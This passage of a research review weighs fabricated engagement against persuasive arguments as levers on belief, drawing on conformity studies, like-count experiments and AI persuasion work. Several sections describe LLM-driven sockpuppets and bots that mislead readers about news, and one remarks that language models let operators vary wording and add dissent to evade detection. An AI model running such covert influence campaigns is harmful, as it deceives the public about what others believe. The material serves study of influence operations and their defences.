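In *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (2025), Huang and Lin compared how displayed likes affect liking an advertisement, which other people can see, and clicking on it, which they can't. Users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, saw an ad with no likes, one like, or all the likes it had really received. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Lin works, the experiment covered more than 5.5 million ad views across 82 advertisements. Showing a single like raised both liking and clicking by nearly one percentage point, a large increase for ads that few people respond to. Showing more likes increased liking further, but not clicking.

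Because liking an ad is public and clicking on it is private, the experiment can help separate normative influence from informational influence. If people treated every like as new evidence that the ad was worth a look, further likes should have produced further clicks. If people responded to likes only to fit in, even the first like should have left clicks unchanged. The results suggest that the first like gave people some information, while later likes mainly added pressure to conform.

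In *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2026), Huang and Lin propose that viewers discount large numbers of likes because they suspect many came from people following the crowd. Readers of the high street thread could discount forty approving neighbours for the same reason. Two further results fit this explanation. In online studies, people became less willing to click when the researchers suggested that likes reflected peer pressure. More likes did bring more clicks for little-known brands, where viewers had less other information.

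Likes and clicks differ in more than who can see them, however. A like takes one tap, while a click interrupts the person's reading. One like might also be enough to show that an ad is not a scam, in which case later likes would add no information even if they were all sincere. And making likes private does not always change how people use them. When X hid who liked posts in June 2024, researchers compared 153,704 posts from before and after and found no detectable rise in likes for content that could embarrass the person liking it.

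Larger counts do sometimes bring clicks. In experiments with Facebook advertisements, the odds that someone clicked on an informational ad rose by 3 percent for every 100 likes from strangers. At that rate, forty fake likes would raise the odds by

1.03^(40/100) − 1 ≈ 1.2 percent

An advertiser with millions of viewers might care about this, but a reader of one forum thread would hardly be affected.

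Sharing is closer to the concerns about influence operations, because it exposes other people to the story. Researchers at Indiana University built Fakey, a game that imitates a social media feed, and placed a random engagement count beside each news article. When the count was high, players were more likely to like or share articles from low-credibility sources and less likely to fact-check them. The drop in fact-checking is more worrying, since it suggests that people relied on the count instead of checking for themselves. But sharing a false story in a game harms nobody, and sharing a story does not prove that someone believes it.

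Approval can also be directed at a post's writer, as in the Reddit award experiment that Oda and colleagues published in July 2026. Many recipients noticed the awards, and they were more likely to reply privately to a human account than to a bot. Yet the awards did not make recipients more active or their language more positive. After a human account gave an award praising the recipient's moral integrity, the recipient's posts and comments attracted more votes, but this result disappears with a stricter test.

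A stricter test also weakens the finding that lottery awards from a bot reduced activity. The researchers compared eight kinds of award with no award, which raises the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.006. The strongest result for reduced activity had a p-value of 0.009, so it would not meet that threshold.

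The lack of an increase is not conclusive either. An earlier Reddit experiment found that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute. That experiment had a larger sample for each comparison and took place before Reddit redesigned its awards, so either difference could explain the contrast. Oda and colleagues also speculate that people have become more cynical about signals that take little effort to send as AI accounts have spread. Their experiment is mainly relevant to operators who hope to encourage real supporters by rewarding them. It did not test whether other readers trusted a comment more because it had a badge beneath it.

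### What people believe

Few experiments have directly tested whether the number of votes or likes on a post changes what readers believe. In July 2020, during the Covid pandemic, researchers preregistered their hypotheses and ran two such experiments with a total of 1,384 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States. Each participant saw six tweets by strangers, three that put public health first and three that put the economy first. For some people, the health tweets had 50 to 100 likes and 10 to 20 retweets, while the economy tweets had no more than 10 likes and one retweet. For others, the counts were reversed, and some of the Americans saw low counts on all six tweets. The participants then rated policies such as closing the borders and banning gatherings.

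On average, the counts had no effect on these ratings. By a rough calculation, a sample of this size gives a margin of error of at most 0.06 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a very small effect. It would have detected an effect as large as the 0.36 standard deviations from an open conversation about universal basic income, although opinions on that subject may be easier to change.

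One possible reason is that people hardly looked at the numbers. Afterwards, only 34 percent could say which side's tweets had received more likes, about the same as if they had guessed at random among "health", "economy" and "neither".

The results were different for the 359 participants who spent more than an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter, whose views moved by about 0.12 standard deviations toward the side with more likes. Nearly all of this shift came from the 139 who had correctly answered the question about the likes, whose views moved by about 0.38. If the figure is right, likes have a substantial effect on a small group of people who use social media heavily and notice the counts. That group might matter more than its size suggests, because heavy users in the study also reported talking about politics more often.

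There are reasons to doubt this result. Heavy social media use was one of many characteristics the researchers planned to examine in the first experiment, and they gave it priority in the second only after it had produced a result. They also asked about the likes after showing the tweets, so the people who answered correctly may have differed from the rest in other ways. This clearly happened among lighter users, who tended to notice the likes when the likes favoured their existing views. For heavy users, the result held after the researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes.

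Before the six tweets, a further group of about 740 Americans saw an unrelated tweet and answered questions about it, including how many likes it had. The researchers did this to draw attention to the counts. If inattention explained the weak average effect, this group's views should have moved more, but the effect among heavy users vanished. Perhaps the question made people think about what a like is worth, and they decided that it was not worth much. If so, likes influence people who notice them without reflecting on them, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

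Research on brands also gives little reason to expect likes to change attitudes much. In *Does Liking Lead to Loving*, John, Emrich and colleagues report five experiments and two meta-analyses, with more than 14,000 participants, on what happens when consumers "like" a brand on social media. They found little sign that a like by itself improves attitudes or increases purchases, either for the person who clicked or for that person's friends. People who saw that a friend had liked a brand online were less likely to buy it than people who learned that the friend liked it in the ordinary sense, as one would expect if an online like takes almost no effort to send.

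So a bare number can change which items people try, how they rate them and, at least in a simulated feed, what they share. The step from there to belief is mostly an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a person who reads more comments on one side will meet more of that side's arguments. Suppose that fake upvotes raise the share of visitors who read a comment from 10 to 13 percent, and that the comment moves each reader by 6 points, about as much as a single AI-written message in the British experiments. The average visitor then moves by an extra

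0.03 × 6 = 0.18 points

All of that movement comes from the argument, so a comment that reads only "this will kill the shops, end of" may produce almost none. The votes could do more only by making the comment more convincing, or by convincing people who never read it that their neighbours are right. The Covid experiments tested for such an effect and found none on average. But they used fewer than 100 likes per tweet, in a single sitting, on a subject everyone had been hearing about for months, so they don't show how thousands of likes over several weeks might affect opinions on a less familiar subject.

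## Measuring what apparent agreement does

People can easily overlook a like count, as most participants in the Covid experiments seem to have done. Several people contradicting them, in person or in comments under the same post, are harder to overlook. Experiments with such groups often find larger effects than the experiments with likes, but their results are harder to interpret because either the number of people or their arguments could have caused the effect.

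### A majority that gives no reasons

Solomon Asch's line-matching task is a good test of whether numbers alone sway people, because the actors in the group never explained their answers. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported results for 123 college students, each in a group where everyone else had been told to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who match the lines by themselves make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but these students went along with the majority in 36.8 percent of their answers. About a quarter of the students never went along with it.

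Asch also varied the number of actors:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (percent) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

Three opponents had nearly the full effect. If readers of the high street thread behaved the same way, an operator would gain little from the other thirty-seven accounts.

The group's unanimity mattered more than its size. When one other person gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority cut errors to 9 percent, so the partner helped partly by breaking the unanimity. But when a truthful partner switched to the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the level of students who had faced a united group throughout. On an open forum, one real neighbour who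 disagrees could undo much of a fake crowd's effect, unless the operator buries that neighbour's comment.

Counting wrong answers overstates how much some students' beliefs changed and understates it for others. In interviews afterwards, some students who had gone along with the majority said they had quickly concluded that it was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. Some who never went along had come to believe that the majority was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

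Answering in private should reduce errors, though it did so only modestly in Deutsch and Gerard's version. In a more common design, the actors still answer aloud and only the real participant answers in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that this design is less sensitive because it compares different people, and that it gives the participant a privacy the others apparently lack. Someone singled out like this might feel less like a member of the group, which could lower errors in addition to any effect of having no audience.

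The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the line-judging task with 210 participants and five actors per group, and found an error rate of 33 percent. Paying people for correct answers lowered it only to 25 percent. When political statements replaced the lines, 38 percent of answers conformed, but what people say about politics in front of a group may differ from what they think.

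A study by Levitan and Verhulst, summarised in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, gives better evidence of a change in belief. People's political attitudes shifted after they met a group that unanimously disagreed with them, and the shift persisted. Nobody discussed the issues, so the group's numbers seem to have been enough. In an earlier experiment by Kenneth Hardy on attitudes to divorce, six actors gave reasons along with their opinions. This was closer to real conversation, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the group's numbers from the effect of its reasons.

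### The same arguments from more speakers

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, varied how many AI agents presented the same arguments. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The participants knew the agents were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Either a single agent made all the scripted arguments, or several agents took turns making them in the same order.

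Participants who faced one disagreeing agent moved 0.16 points away from its position on a scale from 1 to 6, while those who faced three moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position. The difference of 0.67 points is equivalent to about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as large as the effect of some entire conversations with persuasive AI. But each group had only about 30 people, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 22 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The number of agents made a clear difference for video games but none for self-driving cars.

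Five agents did not shift people's views reliably more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that some participants resisted because five opposing agents felt too pushy. That is plausible, but the groups were too small to show that five agents are less persuasive than three. When the agents agreed with the participants, five left them with more extreme views than three did, although neither group differed reliably from people who had talked to one agent.

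If the extra movement is real, the number of speakers caused it, since the arguments were identical. The larger groups seem to have worked mainly through pressure to fit in. One participant in the single-agent group reported pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". The software's host probably added to the pressure by pointing out that the other agents all agreed.

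Participants did not report more informational influence from larger groups. The questionnaire measured this partly with the statement "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who had only given in to pressure could also agree with. A separate, more helpful question found that extra agents did not make the arguments seem better. Among people whose views the agents opposed, 32 percent found the arguments convincing with one agent, 27 percent with three and 36 percent with five.

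This makes sense if participants saw the agents as one system repeating itself, as Song and colleagues suggest. Five agents running on the same model don't judge independently. Sockpuppets hide their common source, so the experiment may understate how informative people would find agreement among five apparent humans.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, removed arguments altogether. In groups of 24, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. They did this for 40 rounds. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the group's final descriptions were:

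| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.695 |
| 12.5 percent | about 0.75 |
| 33.3 percent | 0.534 |
| 50 percent | about 0.59 |
| 75 percent | 0.725 |

A few agents helped people settle on a common description, but a larger minority disrupted this. When agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement was strong again, but the group had adopted the agents' style, using words such as "triangle" and "square" instead of the "rabbit" and "sit" used in groups with few agents. Unlike agreement, the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary rose steadily with their share of the group, and it was already about 61 percent when they made up a third of the group.

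Although they had adopted their group's final description, people in the group with the most agents agreed with it less than people in the group with the fewest. This looks like going along without being persuaded, which is sensible in a game that rewards matching. Someone can write "triangle" because the next partner probably will, without having changed their mind about anything. The exact pattern is also uncertain, because each share of agents seems to represent a single group, so only six people experienced the 75 percent condition. The dip at one third also disappeared when the researchers used a weaker model.

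### When following a majority is reasonable

Following a majority is often a good way to be right. Suppose again that any neighbour judges the high street plan correctly 60 percent of the time. A reader who adopts the majority view of three neighbours will be right about 65 percent of the time, and with 41 neighbours this rises to about 90 percent. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. It requires that each person does better than chance and that their errors are independent, so that one neighbour's mistake doesn't make the next neighbour's more likely.

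Real neighbours are never fully independent, because they read the same local paper and talk to one another. A standard formula for the number of independent judgments that n related ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between people's errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, forty neighbours are worth about eight independent ones. If they all copy a single neighbour, the correlation is 1 and they are worth one.

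A fake crowd's agreement is even weaker evidence than that, because its operator may not have judged the plan at all, and readers usually can't check. Asch also wrote that a productive consensus requires "that each individual contribute independently out of his experience and insight".

Readers often fail to discount agreement even when they can see that it comes from a single source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, compared a true consensus, in which several reports drew on different primary sources, with a false one, in which they all relied on the same source. Across four experiments, people were equally confident in both conclusions, even right after saying that a true consensus was more believable.

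The failure is not universal, since Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) found that the independence of sources affects how persuasive an argument is when people can see why independence matters. That may also explain why Song's participants gave no extra weight to five agents, because people who know they are talking to AI have an obvious reason to suspect that the agents share a source.

Even a little suspicion should change how a careful reader treats a crowd. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one operator runs every account in the thread and would have posted the same comments whatever the truth. If n accounts approve and none dissent, the odds that they are right should be multiplied by

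(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ)

This comes to 1.39 for one account, 1.87 for three, 1.56 for five and 1.05 for ten. The crowd becomes less convincing beyond three because ten independent neighbours who are each right only 60 percent of the time would hardly ever all agree, so their unanimity points to an operator. (The peak at three depends on these invented numbers, and its resemblance to Asch's results is probably a coincidence.)

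An operator can get around such a reader by adding some dissent and varying the wording, which language models make easy. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) note in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences* that detection software could easily spot older bots by their uniform posts, while newer ones can write like a range of people.

### Crowds that also argue

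Lu and colleagues tested how such bots affect people's judgment of political news. They asked 176 Americans to decide whether news stories were real or fake. A control group saw three comments by real people under each story. A second group also saw three comments by GPT-4o arguing that a real story was fake or a fake one was real. A third group saw GPT-4o argue the same way in replies to the human comments.

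Both kinds of bot made people less accurate, by 0.24 standard deviations for comments and 0.26 for replies. If people are right about 60 percent of the time without bots, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. The loss is then roughly 12 or 13 percentage points. The analysis treated each person's judgments as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but a comparison with one score per person also showed a clear loss.

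Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had some reason to report what they thought. The bots also made people less willing to share real news, especially when the bots wrote comments rather than replies, but no more or less willing to share fake news. An operator who wants to spread doubt about accurate reporting might find this effect more useful than one who wants to spread a particular lie.

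Accuracy fell mainly among people whose politics conflicted with the story. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bots were telling these people what they wanted to hear. That explanation fits real stories, since a conservative who dislikes an accurate story with a liberal slant may welcome a comment that calls it fake. But when a story with a liberal slant was fake, the bots told the same conservative it was real, which the explanation doesn't account for.

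It is unclear whether the number of bot comments or their arguments caused the harm. The two groups with bots saw twice as many contributions as the control group. Many of the extra contributions took the same side, and these also gave reasons. Lu and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the reasons by adding three comments that said only "fake" or "real". They could also have isolated the effect of the number of comments by comparing the same reasons given in one comment and spread across three.

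Research on fake grassroots comments, often called astroturfing, has the same problem but offers a clue. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments that appeared to come from ordinary users. The comments changed participants' opinions and reduced their certainty. Some participants first received one of three kinds of warning. Only the warning that refuted the specific arguments in the comments helped, and its effect was brief.

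Refuting the arguments should not have helped much if people had responded only to the number of commenters, so the result suggests that the arguments also influenced them. A specific warning may also have made people more suspicious of the commenters, however. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect the public, because a campaign to warn people would have to anticipate each argument and repeat its warnings, while an operator with a language model can easily switch to new arguments.

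### Real comments under an advocacy group's posts

For *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first advertised its posts on Facebook to collect comments from real users. They then showed posts about environmental justice to about a million other users, who saw either no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each. Their software hid new comments as they arrived, so later users saw only the chosen comments.

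Opposing comments raised the number of people who reacted, commented or shared from about 20 to 29 per 100,000. They also raised clicks on the group's link from about 228 to 262 per 100,000, while supportive comments had little effect on either. Most of the additional reactions and comments supported the original post. The opposing comments may have prompted some of the group's sympathisers to speak up, which an operator posting fake hostile comments would not want.

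Facebook data can't show what users believed, so Donati and Song ran a second experiment with 3,868 people recruited online. Each participant saw three posts, which had either no comments, two supportive comments each, or two opposing comments each. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the group's position by 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the effect of the open AI conversation about universal basic income. They also reduced the share of participants who promised the group part of a possible lottery prize, which fell by 5.5 percentage points from 73 percent. Supportive comments again had no clear effect, perhaps because the posts already made the supportive case.

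Comments from only two strangers changed what some participants thought other people believed. Democrats who saw opposing comments estimated that progressive views were less common among the other participants. This change was smaller for Republicans and absent for Independents. Donations fell among both Democrats and Republicans, however, so the change in perceived opinion probably explains only part of the effect.

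The comments may not have contained much argument either. Only about 8 to 11 percent of those Donati and Song collected in the first stage offered facts or elaboration. If the comments they chose for the experiments were typical, readers mostly saw disapproval with few reasons. But a short hostile comment can still persuade by raising a doubt about an organisation that is new to the reader. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of learning that somebody disapproves.

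These comments were genuine, but they gave a distorted picture of opinion. Only around 1 percent of the users reached in the first stage wrote anything, and those who did were more hostile than the silent majority who only clicked a reaction. In an article about the research, Donati and Song call the commenters a "vocal minority". Instead of inventing such a minority, an operator can sometimes get a similar result by making a real one more visible.

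### Six covert accounts on a private network

In most of these experiments, people saw the crowd once and answered questions soon afterwards. Alister, Ransom and colleagues, in *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns* (2025), tried to make the setting more like ordinary social media. They built a private network called Magpie Social, where 311 Americans talked to one another under pseudonyms for at least half an hour a day over three days. The main topics were transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine.

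The researchers ran the network for three separate weeks, with different participants each week. In one week they did not interfere. In the others, they secretly controlled six accounts that posted 100 prepared messages, all with left-wing talking points in one week and right-wing ones in the other. These messages made up less than 5 percent of the posts, and participants knew from the instructions that some users might have a hidden agenda.

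Participants rated their agreement with 48 political statements from 0 to 100 before and after using the network. Those who had shared it with the right-wing accounts ended up 1.32 points further right than the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.3. Only half of the statements concerned the four main topics, so if the whole shift came from those, it would average about 2.6 points on each. That is well below the 6 or 7 points from a single AI-written message in the British experiments, but participants here did not have to read the covert posts, and real users often argued back.

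The left-wing accounts had no detectable effect. The estimated shift was 0.14 points to the right, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.1, so a shift to the left as large as the right-wing accounts' effect is unlikely. One possible reason is that the participants already leaned left and wrote more left-wing than right-wing posts in all three weeks. A hundred more left-wing posts would then have added few new arguments and done little to change the apparent balance of opinion, while right-wing posts could have added new arguments and changed that balance.

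All these intervals are probably too narrow. Everyone in a given week talked to the same people, so one memorable quarrel could have influenced many participants at once, and each version of the experiment ran only once. Alister and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

There is some evidence that the right-wing accounts made right-wing views seem more popular. Participants in that week came to place themselves about 2 points further left relative to other Americans than the control group did, even though their own beliefs had moved right. They apparently came to think the rest of the country was more right-wing than they had assumed. But the researchers found no significant tendency for the people whose impression changed most to move furthest right, as would be expected if the impression had changed their beliefs. A modest relationship could be hard to detect with so few people.

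For ethical reasons, the covert accounts in Magpie Social did not support one another, and they never liked a post or answered a reply. Magpie Social therefore provides little evidence about most kinds of fabricated engagement. The accounts appeared to be six strangers arguing for the same side, so both their arguments and their number could have had an effect. A crossed design, which varies the arguments and the approving crowd separately, could show how much each contributed.

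## Comparing both channels in one experiment

One way to decide which channel is stronger would be to compare a good figure for each. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024), some participants saw misleading headlines along with the percentage of earlier participants who believed them. When that percentage was favourable, people rated the headlines 0.43 standard deviations more reliable than a control group did. An open conversation with a persuasive AI moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.36. The percentage alone seems to have had a larger effect than the conversation.

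That conclusion would be a mistake, because the two studies differ in almost everything else. Traberg and colleagues asked how reliable an unfamiliar headline seemed, which few people have a settled view about, while the other study concerned basic income, which many people already have a view on. Expressing both effects in standard deviations doesn't make them comparable, since a standard deviation only describes how much the people in one study differ from each other.

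The experiments also differ in how closely participants attended to what they were shown. The percentages were part of what people had to judge, while most participants in the Covid experiments never noticed the likes. Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to attend to the argument.

The hardest difference to remove is the dose. Nobody knows how many upvotes equal one good argument, so a researcher who compares four thousand upvotes with a weak argument may get the opposite result from one who compares four upvotes with a strong argument.

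### Crossing arguments with support

A crossed design removes most of these differences. Researchers show every combination of the two factors, fabricated engagement and persuasive content, to similar people, on the same topic, and ask everyone the same question afterwards.

For the high street thread, the strong argument against the plan could be the one with traffic counts, and the weak one "this will kill the shops, end of". Each could appear either with no visible support or with forty upvotes and a few affirmations. The researchers assign each reader to one of the four versions by chance, and then ask privately how far the reader agrees, from 0 to 100, that the street should stay open to cars. Suppose the average answers are:

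| | No support | Forty upvotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Strong argument | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Average | 52.5 | 56.5 | |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average across the levels of the other factor. For argument strength, this is 58 − 51 = 7 points, and for support it is 56.5 − 52.5 = 4 points. In this invented town, argument strength has the larger effect.

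The interaction measures whether one factor changes the effect of the other. Upvotes add 6 points to the strong argument but only 2 to the weak one, so the interaction is 6 − 2 = 4 points. Perhaps upvotes lead people to read the comment more carefully, which helps only if the argument is strong. If upvotes had instead added 6 points to the weak argument and 2 to the strong one, they would be substituting for good reasons, and operators with weak arguments would benefit most from buying them.

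The gap between the two main effects (7 − 4 = 3 points) always equals the result for the strong argument without support minus the result for the weak argument with it (here 55 − 52), because the other two cells cancel out. Researchers who only want to rank the channels could therefore run just those two versions, but they would learn nothing about the interaction.

Even a crossed design compares the two channels only at the strengths the researchers chose. They can make that choice less arbitrary by having separate readers rate the arguments beforehand and by testing several vote counts that a real operator could plausibly produce. The experiment would then show the range of conditions under which each channel is stronger, which is more useful than a single winner.

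### Applause, speakers and percentages

Social psychologists ran a version of this experiment long before social media, using applause instead of upvotes. Axsom, Yates and Chaiken (1987), in *Audience Response as a Heuristic Cue in Persuasion*, had students listen to a recorded speech in favour of probation as an alternative to prison. The arguments were strong or weak, and the audience on the recording sounded enthusiastic or unenthusiastic. The researchers also varied how much reason the listeners had to care about the issue.

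The audience's reaction swayed the less involved listeners but had little influence on the more involved ones, who paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Applause is close to an affirmation, so this is some of the best evidence from people for comparing the two channels. It suggests that neither channel is stronger for everyone. But applause is harder to miss than a number on a forum, and clapping takes a little more effort than clicking.

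Harkins and Petty (1981), in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, varied the number of speakers and the number of different arguments. Three speakers who each gave a different strong argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three, and more than three speakers who repeated the same argument. The two factors therefore interacted, with extra speakers helping mainly when they gave extra arguments. When the arguments were weak, extra speakers could make a message less persuasive. Harkins and Petty explain that each new speaker prompts people to think afresh, which strengthens good arguments but also exposes bad ones.

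In later work, they found that the advantage of several speakers depended on people regarding them as independent, and disappeared when the speakers had formed their views together as a committee. This fits the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which extra speakers that people knew to be AI did not make the arguments more convincing. The finding is less reassuring about sockpuppets, because a language model can give each one a different reason.

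Traberg and colleagues didn't vary argument quality, but their five experiments, with 20,477 participants, help to show which signals are strong enough to be worth varying alongside it. In the largest test of engagement counts, 7,788 people saw false headlines with high, low or no counts of likes, retweets and comments. People who saw high counts and people who saw low counts gave nearly the same ratings. Both groups trusted the headlines less than people who saw no counts, possibly because the counts made the headlines look as if they came from social media.

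A further 628 people also estimated how many others believed each headline. Engagement counts made no detectable difference to their estimates, but the percentages from earlier participants made a large difference. Estimates averaged 61 out of 100 when earlier participants had supposedly believed the headlines, 49 in the control group and 32 when they had supposedly rejected them. Comments had a weaker effect, and estimates averaged 55 under approving comments and 45 under sceptical ones.

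Traberg and colleagues conclude that social signals influence belief only when they change people's impression of what the public thinks. The results fit this conclusion, which would also explain why likes so often fail to influence belief. However, the evidence that this impression changes people's own beliefs is only correlational, and people who believe a headline for other reasons may assume that others believe it too. The approving comments also gave some reasons for belief. For example, a comment under a headline about baby formula included the claim that babies need "real breast milk which is always sterile". The percentages are a cleaner test of support without reasons because they contained no such claims.

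One of the five experiments used a crossed design. Researchers told 790 Americans that a fictitious news outlet had high or low credibility and that it shared or opposed their politics. Shared politics raised the perceived reliability of false headlines by 0.75 rating points when the outlet was described as credible, but by only 0.23 when it wasn't, which was too little to rule out chance. Because both factors describe the source, the experiment can't show whether argument or support has more influence. It does show why averages can mislead, since the average effect of shared politics, about half a point, doesn't match the effect for either kind of outlet.

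### When signals should beat arguments

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicts the pattern in the applause experiment. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the *central route*, on which the quality of the arguments matters most. Others take the *peripheral route* and rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the audience's reaction. In the closely related heuristic model, Chaiken describes these cues as rules of thumb and explicitly includes audience characteristics among them.

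Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) provided the classic test. Students thought they were rating the sound quality of recordings about a change in university policy. According to JoVE, a publisher of videos about scientific methods, some students heard that the change would affect them soon and others that it was some way off. The arguments used either data and statistics or personal opinions and anecdotes, and the source's expertise also varied. Macmillan's textbook chart of the results, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows that argument strength had more effect than the source when the change was close and less when it was remote. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, found a similar pattern for magazine advertisements endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens.

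In the high street example, the model predicts that a shop owner will read the traffic counts, while someone who rarely visits the town centre will notice the upvotes. Most people who scroll past a thread have little at stake, which favours fabricated engagement, whereas AI persuasion experiments favour argument because they pay participants to concentrate for several minutes. Both groups of researchers could therefore be right about the conditions they studied.

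The model also predicts how long opinion changes last. Petty and colleagues reported that changes from the central route tend to last and to predict later behaviour, while changes from the peripheral route tend to fade. An experiment that measures belief only once, straight after the message, may therefore overstate the lasting influence of upvotes. For a purpose such as swinging a vote next month, the two channels might rank differently than they do straight after the message.

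Some evidence suggests that inattention doesn't always make engagement signals more influential than arguments, because readers have to notice a signal for it to affect them. In Traberg's experiment with comments, approving and sceptical comments produced clearly different ratings only after the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check. In the Covid experiments, likes seemed to influence only the heavy social media users who had noticed them. Signals may therefore work best on readers who look closely enough to see them but don't care enough to check the argument. It is unclear how many forum readers fit that description.

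The line between an argument and a cue is also less clear than the two routes suggest, because the number of arguments in a message can work like either content or a cue. It worked like content in an experiment in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), where people who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and their liking for the speaker made no difference. But *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which it worked like a cue, since people who apparently relied on rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. The finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI persuades more when it makes more claims is ambiguous in the same way.

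A single signal can also play any of four roles in the model, according to Sparks and Areni's *Style Versus Substance*: it can be an argument itself, act as a cue, bias how people assess the arguments, or distract people from assessing them. Forty upvotes could do any of these. The model can therefore explain most results after the fact, so it is more convincing where researchers predicted the result in advance, as Axsom and colleagues did.

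Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is only one route to persuasion. In their view, arguments and cues are both evidence, and the classic experiments confused the kind of evidence with how hard it was to process, because the arguments were long and the source information was short. When they gave people longer and more complex information about a source, it had more effect on those who were motivated to think. If they are right, a vote count works on uninvolved readers because it is quick to read. Many detailed testimonials, which an AI system can write in minutes, might influence the shop owner as well.

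### Four accounts against one

The most direct recent test of whether a crowd of accounts is more persuasive than a single account had no human participants. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, simulated small social networks of AI agents. They matched exposure, so the audience saw the same number of hostile messages in each of the conditions compared. Without this control, four accounts might appear more persuasive than one only because they posted four times as much.

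Each simulation had twelve ordinary agents with different personas, whose initial positions were balanced between support and opposition. Over six rounds, they posted, updated their positions and voted on one another's posts. All topics concerned platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. In each of the last five rounds, every agent saw five posts, including one from a hostile account pushing a fixed position. In one condition, a single account wrote all the hostile posts. In another, four accounts took turns, each writing its own versions of the same argument. In both conditions, hostile posts received 60 views per simulation (12 agents × 5 rounds).

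The researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the results, then ran 448 simulations with seven small open-weight models. They measured movement toward the hostile position on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Models | Advantage of four accounts over one | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four core models | +0.057 | −0.009 to 0.125 |
| Three larger models | −0.040 | −0.113 to 0.035 |

Neither result shows a reliable advantage from spreading the message across four accounts. The scale is six units wide, so the upper ends of the intervals correspond to about 2.1 and 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for these agents and topics.

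The experiment is weaker evidence about fake crowds in general. Usman and Williamson varied the number of accounts and the wording together, so a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other. The agents saw the hostile accounts' posts one at a time and never saw four of the accounts agree in the same thread. Every vote came from an ordinary agent in the simulation, so the attack included no fabricated votes. The main comparison is also between the two attacks, so it doesn't show how much the hostile posts influenced anyone. If a single account had almost no influence, three more would have had little to add to.

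Holding exposure fixed also removes the extra exposure that real operators want from a crowd. Usman and Williamson make this point themselves and warn against concluding that coordination is harmless.

In both groups of models, agents whose feed showed popular posts by their peers ended up writing in more similar words than agents that saw only the topic, but their opinions didn't clearly converge. Judging influence by the wording of posts would therefore have suggested an effect that the agents' stated positions don't support.

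In an earlier, exploratory stage of the same project, Usman and Williamson had two AI models label the final stance of agents' posts in a test of ways to counter misinformation. The models gave the same label only 43.6 percent of the time, when about 24 percent would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.258. Even the direction in which the treatment appeared to move the agents depended on which model labeled the posts. The researchers declined to rank the treatments, and in the 448 later simulations they relied on the positions the agents reported themselves. Any experiment that uses AI to score changes of opinion needs to check the scores against human judgments first.

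### Majorities and better arguments in AI groups

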